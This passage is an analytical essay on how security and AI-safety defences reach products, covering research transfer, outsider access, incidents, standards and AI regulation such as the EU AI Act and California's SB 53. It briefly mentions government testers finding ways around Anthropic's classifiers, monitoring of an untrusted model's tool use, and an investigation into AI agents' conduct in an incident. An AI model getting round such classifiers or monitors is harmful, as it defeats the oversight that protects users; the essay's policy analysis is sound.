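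The four months for Constitutional Classifiers cover only the end of the project, because a company can wait to publish until a technique is nearly ready to use. The project also built on much older methods. Cascades, which the later version of the filter uses, date back to at least 2001 in machine learning.

A second bias comes from leaving out techniques that haven't arrived yet. Suppose researchers publish ten techniques at the end of 2023, and the first takes one year to reach a product, the second two years, and the last ten. The average delay is 5.5 years. By the end of 2026, though, only the first three have arrived, and their average delay is two years. This effect could explain much of the apparent speed with which AI research reaches products.

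The older rows are biased toward techniques that succeeded, because people are more likely to remember those. SoftBound, a thorough memory defence that was too slow for developers to accept, has no product date, so a table like this leaves it out. We therefore can't conclude from the dates that AI defences reach products faster than older ones did.

### Four ways into a product

Pfleeger lists five ways for a technology to reach an organisation. Its makers may know people there, somebody there may read about it, it may come as an easy-to-use package, an existing supplier may recommend it, or a rule may require it. Personal contact was the most common and most effective way in the research Pfleeger cites. At NASA, most successful transfers happened outside the channels the agency had set up for them.

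The best-known successes in static analysis, formal methods and encryption also relied heavily on people.

The researchers who founded Coverity sold their own tool. When customers couldn't understand some of its findings, the same researchers decided which checks to leave out.

Research can reach a product when a company that would use it buys the researchers' start-up. Facebook's Infer grew out of academic work on separation logic, a way of proving facts about how programs use memory. Several of the researchers founded the start-up Monoidics, which Facebook bought in 2013. They moved to Facebook with the tool, so when programmers ignored its overnight reports, they were there to fit it into code review.

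Research can reach product teams when a company hires the researchers. Amazon Web Services built an automated reasoning group under Byron Cook, who had worked on program proofs at Microsoft Research. It also hired Ankush Desai, who helped design P, a specification language that AWS now uses alongside TLA+.

WhatsApp adopted the existing encryption protocol from the messaging app now called Signal instead of designing its own. Signal's developers worked with WhatsApp's engineers on the change, which took from 2014 to 2016. This approach suits encryption because a protocol has an exact specification, and a company that alters it may break its security.

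In all four cases, somebody who understood the method stayed to adapt it or help install it. This makes sense, because a paper rarely explains which parts of a method an engineer can safely drop. But all four were successes, so we can't use them to estimate how often the same arrangement fails.

Having an expert in the company doesn't guarantee that it will adopt a technique quickly. Two of the four people who wrote the 2005 paper on control-flow integrity worked at Microsoft Research, but Microsoft still took ten years to add the technique to Windows. The expert also doesn't have to be the inventor. Amazon's first users of TLA+ were engineers who learned it and then persuaded their colleagues to try it.

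### What AI companies study

The largest AI companies employ many safety researchers, so a technique may reach a product without ever leaving the company. What they choose to study therefore matters a lot.

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) sorted 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They gave each paper a single category, based mainly on its title and abstract.

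| Research area | Papers |
|---|---|
| Improving training on human feedback | 31 |
| Interpretability | 19 |
| Robustness to unusual or hostile inputs | 10 |
| Testing for dangerous abilities | 9 |
| Tendencies to seek power | 3 |
| Honesty | 3 |
| Systems that are safe by design | 2 |
| Unlearning | 2 |
| Deliberately misbehaving models, built for study | 1 |
| Safety among several interacting AI systems | 0 |
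| Controlling a model that may work against its developer | 0 |

Delaney and colleagues also asked what companies stood to gain from each kind of work: a better reputation, easier compliance with regulation or a more useful product. Companies had published little on safety by design, interacting AI systems and models deliberately made to misbehave, and they seemed unlikely to gain stronger reasons to publish more. Delaney and colleagues therefore expected these three areas to progress slowly without outside funding.

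The list is now out of date. It has no papers on controlling untrusted models, but by September 2026 OpenAI was monitoring GPT-6 Astra's tool use. The count also leaves out unpublished research, so the companies may have been working on control privately in 2024.

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected a much larger sample of 9,439 papers on generative AI, published by five companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. They classified 1,178 of these as research on safety or reliability. The companies increasingly concentrated on training models to behave well and testing them before release.

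Strauss and colleagues then searched the full set for work on risks in actual use, including medicine, finance, misinformation and the ways AI can manipulate people. These topics made up about 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities', after dividing the credit for joint papers. Only six company papers dealt with behavioural problems such as flattery and persuasion.

These figures are rough. Strauss and colleagues used language models to classify the safety papers and searched for the risks by keyword, so they would have missed a relevant paper that used different words. The universities' share was also low, so commercial motives can't be the whole explanation.

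Only four papers in the database covered moderation and filtering, although filters are now among the most widely used protections. Published research is evidently a poor guide to what companies deploy, and a university researcher who read only the papers could easily conclude that filtering was a minor topic.

Strauss and colleagues found surprisingly little joint authorship between the companies and the universities, but noted that researchers constantly move between them. AI techniques may therefore also reach companies through the researchers who join them, much as Infer did.

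### What outsiders can't get

The most useful thing outsiders lack is production traffic, the requests that real users send. Public collections of conversations can only partly replace it. For *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Anthropic used one such collection, WildChat, to set how often its experimental filters would refuse. An outsider could have done that too, but only Anthropic could run the silent trial on its own traffic that measured the final system's refusal rate.

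Strauss and colleagues list other records that companies keep private, including reports of safety incidents and the data used to adjust a model's behaviour. Universities sometimes get access through partnerships, but the company usually has to approve publication.

Outsiders also can't inspect the internals of the leading hosted models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that outside evaluators rarely, if ever, receive a model's training data, chain of thought or internals, or even basic documentation of how the developer trained and deployed it. Without this access, outsiders can't build some defences for these models at all. A university can design a probe using an open-weight model, but only Google can train one on Gemini's activations and test whether it works.

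Computing power is the third shortage. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars and estimate that it has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. Companies also have stronger models in-house than the ones they sell. An outsider who wants to test a new way of filtering training data at full scale would have to train a leading model, perhaps more than once. Lack of compute is a much smaller obstacle to testing probes and other additions to a finished model.

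### Access or intention?

This access could explain why companies adopt their own researchers' work quickly. But companies may also pay mainly for research on things they already plan to use. That research would ship quickly even if insiders had no other advantage.

Constitutional Classifiers fit the second explanation well. Anthropic's own policy required strong protection against misuse for any model that could significantly help with weapons such as biological ones. The company expected its models to reach that level soon, so it already had a use for the filter. Access still helped with the last part of the work. Anthropic says it cut false positives significantly between research and production, and it planned to keep refining the filter with customer feedback.

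Probes are better evidence that access matters. The basic method had been public for about ten years, so anyone could have worked on it. But Kramár and colleagues could test it on real user traffic and on the internal activations of the model they wanted to protect, and they could pass their results directly to the people deploying probes at the company.

A lot of in-house research contradicts the simple versions of both explanations. Google DeepMind published CaMeL, but Google's browser team used only part of the idea. OpenAI had a text watermark ready for about three years before it announced that ChatGPT would use one. Interpretability accounted for almost a quarter of the papers in Delaney and colleagues' count, yet it had little production use by early 2026. These companies clearly study techniques they have no firm plan to ship, and having access to a technique doesn't guarantee that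 they will ship it.

When a company needs a defence by a particular date, as Anthropic did, the intention to deploy it probably explains most of the speed with which it reaches the product. Access to data and models matters more when a promising technique fails under real conditions, because someone has to see the failure before they can fix it. A fair test would give outside researchers the same access as insiders, then compare how many of each group's defences reached products.

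### Attempts to open the door

Existing programmes fall far short of that test. In *After the Award*, Lavinda (2026) examined ten that offer AI access to academic and nonprofit researchers, including several from OpenAI and Anthropic. They mostly give out credits, user accounts or computing time, which can ease the shortage of compute but don't provide access to traffic or model internals. Seven reported no measure of use or results, so no one can tell from their public records whether the access led to a better defence, or to any research.

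A university can also delay the use of an award. Lavinda received a 25-person workspace and asked the university's technology department whether supervised students could use it. Eighteen days later, Lavinda had received only an automatic ticket. One researcher's experience doesn't show how common such delays are, but few of the programmes clearly explained how recipients would get permission to use an award.

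*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) proposes levels of access for outside testers, covering what they can do with the model, what the company tells them about it and how much time they get. Strauss and colleagues want companies to share records of their systems in use, with names and other private details protected. Approved academics would get limited samples, accredited auditors would get more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand the rest.

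The second proposal would help more with building defences, since it covers the traffic that outsiders can't access. Companies have good reason to resist it because their records could become evidence in lawsuits. Strauss and colleagues therefore suggest legal protection for companies that share data and for the researchers who study it.

Outsiders sometimes get deeper access after something has gone wrong. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) cites a brief independent investigation from August 2026 into how AI agents behaved and reasoned in the Hugging Face incident. Since the investigation covered the agents' reasoning, the investigators presumably saw at least some of their chain of thought.

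Government institutes have produced the clearest result so far. In September 2025, Anthropic said it had let testers from the British and American AI institutes examine successive versions of its classifiers before and after release. The testers found several ways around them, and one discovery led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards rather than just block that attack. Outsiders with good access can therefore improve a deployed defence within months. But these testers were examining a filter that Anthropic had already decided to use, which is much easier than persuading a company to adopt a defence developed elsewhere.

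## Incidents, standards and law as outside pressure

Outside pressure (*P* in the adoption condition) can come from an embarrassing failure, a demanding customer, a certification body or a law. It has often brought existing techniques into products within a few years, but it has also kept a bad technique in use for decades.

### A chip that divided wrongly

In 1994 Thomas Nicely, a mathematics professor in Virginia, found that Intel's Pentium processor got some divisions wrong. Dividing 4,195,835 by 3,145,727 gives about 1.33382, but the Pentium gave 1.33374. The chip chose each digit of an answer using a lookup table, and some of the table's entries were missing. Intel blamed a faulty script for leaving out five entries. *Intel's $475 million error* (2024) traces the fault to a mathematical mistake that left out 16, only five of which cause wrong answers. Anyone who thought the chip could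 never reach those entries had no reason to test them.

Intel considered the division flaw in its Pentium chip extremely minor, and for most customers it was. The company estimated that an ordinary spreadsheet user would get a wrong answer once in 27,000 years. But after weeks of mockery it agreed to replace the faulty chips, which cost $475 million. Companies usually bear only part of the harm from their mistakes, but Intel probably lost far more than its customers did.

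Researchers had developed the main automatic methods for formally verifying hardware in the 1980s, and within about two years of the fault they had used such methods to check division circuits like the Pentium's. AMD, Intel's rival, had researchers prove that its next processor divided correctly. Intel extended formal verification to its later chips, and *The Pentium FDIV bug and recall* credits it with catching several Pentium 4 bugs that could have caused a similar incident. By 2009, Intel engineers were reporting that proof had replaced much of the testing of the part of the Core i7 that carries out instructions.

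This was easier for chips than it would be for most software, because arithmetic has an exact specification and a manufacturer can't usually fix a faulty circuit by sending out an update, so a mistake can mean a recall. Intel would probably have used more formal verification eventually, since chips were becoming harder to test, but the $475 million made the expense much easier to justify.

### Microsoft and the worms

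In July 2001 a worm called Code Red spread through Microsoft's web server software by writing past the end of a memory buffer. Another worm, Nimda, followed in September. In January 2002 Bill Gates told Microsoft's employees that when they had to choose between adding features and fixing security problems, "we need to choose security". The Windows team stopped work on new features for about two months while thousands of engineers took security training and reviewed code.

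More worms followed. Slammer, in January 2003, exploited a flaw that Microsoft had fixed six months earlier, but many customers hadn't installed the fix. Blaster spread among home computers that August. In 2004 Microsoft made the Security Development Lifecycle, a set of security practices, compulsory for most of its products. Engineers had to work out how someone might attack a product, run static analysis on the code and pass a security review before release.

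Little of this was new. Researchers had published stack canaries in 1998, and in 1999 Microsoft had bought a company that made static analysis tools. Windows XP had a firewall that could have stopped Blaster, but Microsoft had shipped it turned off. An update in August 2004 turned it on by default, a year after the worm and nearly three years after the firewall first shipped.

By Microsoft's count, Windows Server 2003 needed far fewer serious security fixes in its first year than Windows 2000 had. Microsoft had an interest in that result, and it changed so many things at once that nobody can tell how much each practice helped. The timing suggests that the worms mattered, since Microsoft owned several of the tools before 2001 but made them compulsory only afterwards.

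### An incident that changed little

People should have learned the same lesson thirteen years earlier from the Morris worm of November 1988, which infected several thousand computers, a large share of the internet at the time. It spread partly by sending too much text to a program that used `gets`, a C function that reads input without checking whether it fits.

Within weeks, the US Defense Department's research agency set up a team to coordinate responses to future attacks, but prevention changed much less. Programmers kept writing code with the same kind of mistake, which Code Red exploited in 2001. The C standard didn't drop `gets` until 2011.

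The victims in 1988 were mostly universities and laboratories, and they did most of the cleanup themselves. The companies that sold the software paid nothing comparable to Intel's bill, and few of their customers threatened to leave. Stack canaries would not appear for another decade, and full bounds checking slowed programs far too much. An incident seems most likely to bring a defence into use when it hurts the company that made the product and a practical technique is ready.

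### Credit for proof in aircraft and trains

Certification puts pressure on a company before anything goes wrong. Aviation authorities in the United States and Europe accept DO-178C, a 2011 standard, as a way to show that an aircraft's software is safe enough. The standard sorts software into five levels by the worst effect a failure could have, from A (a catastrophic accident) to E (no effect on safety). At level A, the manufacturer must meet 71 objectives, many of them about testing.

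A supplement, DO-333, lets manufacturers meet some of these objectives with formal proofs. Roughly, a manufacturer has to:

1. State the requirement in a language with an exact mathematical meaning.
2. Justify that the method is sound, meaning that it never declares a false property true.
3. List every assumption behind the proof and justify it.
4. Show that the result still holds for the machine code that will run on the aircraft, if the proof is about the source code.

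The manufacturer can then skip the tests or reviews that the proof replaces. It still has to test the program on the real hardware, because a proof about code doesn't show that the hardware behaves as expected.

This credit can make a proof worth doing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that proving a component correct costs $3 million and replaces $2.5 million of compulsory testing. The proof then adds only $500,000 to the project, whereas a company that didn't have to run the tests would pay the full $3 million. Airbus successfully replaced some unit tests (tests of small pieces of code) with proofs on the A380 years before the DO-333 supplement recognised the practice.

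The 2001 edition of the European railway standard EN 50128 went further and "highly recommended" formal methods for software at the two highest safety levels. A company that chose not to use a highly recommended technique had to explain its alternative. Here too, the practice came before the rule. The driverless Line 14 of the Paris Metro opened in 1998 with about 86,000 lines of safety-critical code produced through formal proof.

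These rules work partly because the software has a limited job and an exact specification, such as never letting two trains occupy the same stretch of track. A chatbot's answers have no such specification.

### Memory safety by request

The US government once tried to use its purchasing power to move programmers to a safer language, Ada, which checks array bounds as a program runs. By 1991 the Defense Department generally had to use Ada for new software, but officials granted many exceptions, and most commercial tools and programmers used other languages, including C. Although the department was a very large customer, it couldn't sustain a language that the rest of the market didn't want, and it dropped the requirement in 1997.

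US agencies have recently relied on advice instead. In November 2022 the National Security Agency recommended moving to memory-safe languages where possible. In 2023 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partners asked software makers to publish plans for doing so. CISA and the FBI later called it dangerous for makers of software for critical services to have no published plan by January 1, 2026. Their guidance was voluntary and exempted products whose support would end before 2030.

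The effect of the agencies' advice is hard to detect. The best-documented success, Google's move to memory-safe languages for new Android code, began about three years before the NSA's advice. The agencies may have helped engineers at other companies persuade their managers, but there seems to be no public count of how many companies published a plan or followed one.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is compulsory for most hardware and software sold in the EU that can connect to a device or network. Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers have had to give the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. The main duties begin on December 11, 2027, when manufacturers will have to sell products without known exploitable flaws and with secure default settings, and provide security updates for at least five years in most cases.

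The Act requires companies to fix flaws for years, which gives them a new reason to avoid creating them. It may therefore do more for memory safety than advice that mentions memory safety by name, even though it doesn't require memory-safe languages or any other specific technique. It is too early to tell, because the Act's main duties haven't started.

### The password rule that outlived its reasons

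For decades, many organisations made employees change their passwords every month or every three months so that a stolen password would soon stop working. Adams and Sasse had already found in 1999 that people coped by writing their passwords down or adding a number to the end.

In 2010, researchers at the University of North Carolina used old passwords from more than 7,000 closed university accounts to test how much protection password changes gave. If they knew one of a user's passwords, they could work out the next one within seconds for 41% of accounts, and in fewer than five guesses for 17%. A thief would also usually use a stolen password at once, long before it expired.

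In 2017, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology advised against routine password changes, recommending a change only when there was evidence that someone had stolen the password. The 2025 revision turned this advice into a prohibition for organisations that follow the institute's standard.

Other rules were slower to change. After 2017, the payment card industry's security standard still required a new password every 90 days, so a shop that followed the better advice could fail its audit. A later version of the standard kept the 90-day change as one option where a password is the only protection.

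Standards can keep a poor technique such as mandatory password expiry in use, because an auditor can easily check whether passwords expire, but not whether expiry prevents any theft. Keeping the rule also protects managers from blame if something goes wrong, because they can show that the company followed the standard. Employees bear most of the burden but don't choose the rule.

### How developers' safety frameworks work

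Before most governments acted, the large AI developers put some pressure on themselves through safety frameworks. In a framework, a company says in advance which dangerous abilities would require stronger protection. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares the frameworks of twelve companies. All twelve include protections for deployed models, nine include capability thresholds, and nine give conditions for stopping a deployment.

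One of Anthropic's thresholds was whether a model could significantly help someone with basic technical training make and use weapons such as biological ones. OpenAI has two capability levels. Models rated "High" need safeguards before release, and those rated "Critical" also need them during development.

In 2025, frameworks like these led companies to deploy safeguards. Anthropic couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached its threshold, so in May it launched the model with its new filter. In July, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as having High capability in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a beginner do serious harm. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards that year because tests couldn't rule out such help.

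These companies acted because they "couldn't rule out" that a model was dangerous. A company that required proof of danger first could delay for months while experts argued about the tests. The companies had also decided in advance what to do, so safety staff didn't have to argue for the filter from scratch just before a launch.

The company still writes the threshold, runs most of the tests and judges the results, and it can change the framework later. The frameworks also focus on a few extreme risks. A prompt injection that empties one customer's bank account would fall far below most of their thresholds, which may be one reason defences against misuse of biology reached products faster than CaMeL did.

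### Duties to disclose and duties to adopt

Governments have started to make some of these promises binding. The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine their developers since August 2026. A developer can follow the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that it complies. The code's safety chapter covers only the most capable models.

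The code requires developers both to disclose information and to adopt safeguards. They must give the EU's AI Office their safety framework and a report on each model. They must also define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model hasn't reached, and adopt safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. The safeguards must withstand deliberate attacks such as jailbreaks. The code gives examples, including filtering training data, filtering inputs and outputs, and training a model to refuse, but developers can choose which safeguards to use.

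California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly requires disclosure. A large developer must publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, its thresholds and safeguards. It must also publish a report when it releases a new frontier model and report critical safety incidents to the state. The law doesn't name a safeguard that every developer must use.

But SB 53 also requires the developer to "implement" and "comply with" its own framework. If the framework includes a filter against biological misuse, leaving it out may break the law. This makes the developer's promises more credible, but it also gives cautious lawyers a reason to make them vague. In September 2026 California adopted laws that set standards for independent audits of AI, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* (2026). Audits could help show whether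 companies keep their promises.

The clearest new duty to adopt safeguards concerns sexual images. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) bans AI systems made to produce realistic intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. It also bans general image generators if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. Suggested safeguards include data cleaning, refusal training and classifiers. Their adequacy depends on whether they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or make them sufficiently unlikely. According to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), the ban took effect on December 2, 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

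| Rule | Duty to disclose | Duty to adopt |
|---|---|---|
| EU code for general-purpose models | Give the AI Office a framework and model reports | Safeguards that keep risk acceptable; the developer chooses them |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a framework and model reports; report critical incidents | Whatever the developer's own framework promises |
| EU ban on abusive intimate images | None specific to the ban | Adequate safeguards where such images are foreseeable |
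| EU marking duty | Covered by the mark itself | Machine-readable marks on text, images, audio and video |
| California's marking law, as it began in August 2026 | Offer users a visible label | Hidden marks in images, audio and video, and a detection tool |

### Marking AI-generated content

The EU's requirement to mark AI-generated content took effect on August 2, 2026, but providers of systems already on the market had until December 2 to comply. Jarovsky gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million, while a text watermark costs almost nothing to run.

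A separate code of practice explains how to comply. According to Munch (2026), in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, signatories promise to make the marks as hard to remove as they can and to give people a way to check for them. They also promise to test both before putting a system on the market. The European Commission (2026) said that once it and the AI Board, which represents the member states, had approved the code, companies could demonstrate compliance by signing. Anthropic reported that about 190 organisations had signed by mid-August.

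California's law took effect on the same day as the EU's, after the California Legislature postponed it from January in *California Assembly Bill 853*. It first applied to services with more than a million monthly users, and covered images, video and audio (Morgan Lewis, *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative*, 2026). Two weeks later, Gonzalez reported a gap in the detection tools the law required (*California's AI labeling law takes effect, testing compliance with missing detection tools*, 2026).

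On September 30 California enacted SB 1000, which took effect immediately, removed the million-user threshold and rewrote the detection duties, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). Large online platforms will have to look for marks from January 2027, and makers of new cameras and recorders will have to offer them from 2028.

The laws clearly affected whether companies watermark text. Anthropic and OpenAI both attributed their watermarks to the EU's AI Act. OpenAI had a working watermark for years but did not announce its use in ChatGPT until two months after the legal duty began. Rijo quotes the company as "not making text watermarking a global default at launch". The technology is the same inside and outside the EU, so the law is the most likely reason for the regional difference.

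A law applies to competitors too, so a company risks losing fewer customers by complying than by adopting the same measure alone. The law's effect can also extend beyond its territory, as with Anthropic's worldwide watermark.

The evidence is weaker for images. Google and OpenAI were already marking them before August 2026, although they knew the law was coming. Uuk summarises reporting that earlier efforts by the leading companies were largely voluntary.

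The law has increased the use of text watermarking, but there is little sign yet that this has helped teachers or readers recognise AI-generated text. Most people still can't use OpenAI's detector, which the company restricted because it could miss watermarks or give false positives. OpenAI describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations.

### Techniques, outcomes or disclosure

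A government can require a particular technique, require a result and let the company choose how to achieve it, or require only that the company publish what it does. Requiring a technique directly raises *P* in the adoption condition, because the company faces a penalty for leaving it out. Liability for harm raises *s*, the share of the harm that the developer bears. Disclosure raises *P* only if customers, journalists or regulators read the information and act on it.

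The best argument for requiring specific techniques is that regulators can check whether they are in place. An inspector can confirm in a day that a model has an input filter, but might need months to estimate how much misuse the filter prevents. Such requirements suit techniques that are cheap, well tested and unlikely to change much.

Few AI defences fit that description. Anthropic's filter went through several designs in about a year, and a law written in early 2025 might have required an earlier, more expensive one. Bengio and colleagues warn that acting too early can entrench ineffective measures, but that waiting for conclusive evidence can leave people exposed to serious harm. Ineffective password rules stayed in use long after the evidence against them was public.

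A law that requires results rather than a specific technique lets developers switch to a better defence without waiting for the law to change. But someone has to measure the results. If a regulator required that fewer than 1% of a set of test attacks succeed, developers would have a reason to train against those attacks and neglect others.

Liability doesn't require the test, but it applies only after real harm, which is too late for a catastrophe. Suppose a company worth $100 billion runs a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage, and a defence costing $300 million a year would remove the risk. The defence prevents $1 billion of expected harm a year, so society should want it. But the company can't lose more than it is worth, so even with full liability its expected loss is only $100 million a year. That is less than the defence costs, so the company would decline it.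 For the worst risks, a government therefore has reason to require safeguards in advance.

A disclosure requirement is the easiest rule to introduce and the least likely to lock in a poor technique. It can also produce the evidence needed for a better law later. But a company can comply with a vague description, and publishing details of a safeguard may help attackers. Disclosing them only to a regulator or an independent auditor reduces that risk, though the public then has to trust the regulator or auditor.

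Some proposals go well beyond disclosure. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined US federal legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing and let the government block dangerous training. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to control. The plan remains a proposal, and it focuses on testing and approval rather than on requiring specific defences.

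The aviation approach looks like the best model for most AI safeguards. The regulator sets objectives that become stricter as the possible harm grows, accepts several ways of meeting them and demands evidence for the one the company chooses. For AI, that evidence should include attacks by independent testers and results from real use. This approach is harder for AI regulators because they have only a few years of experience with systems that change every few months, whereas aviation authorities had decades of accidents and test methods to draw on. AI regulators could reasonably require a few specific protections that are easy to add, such as secure defaults for agents that can spend money, provided that each requirement expires unless someone shows that it still works.
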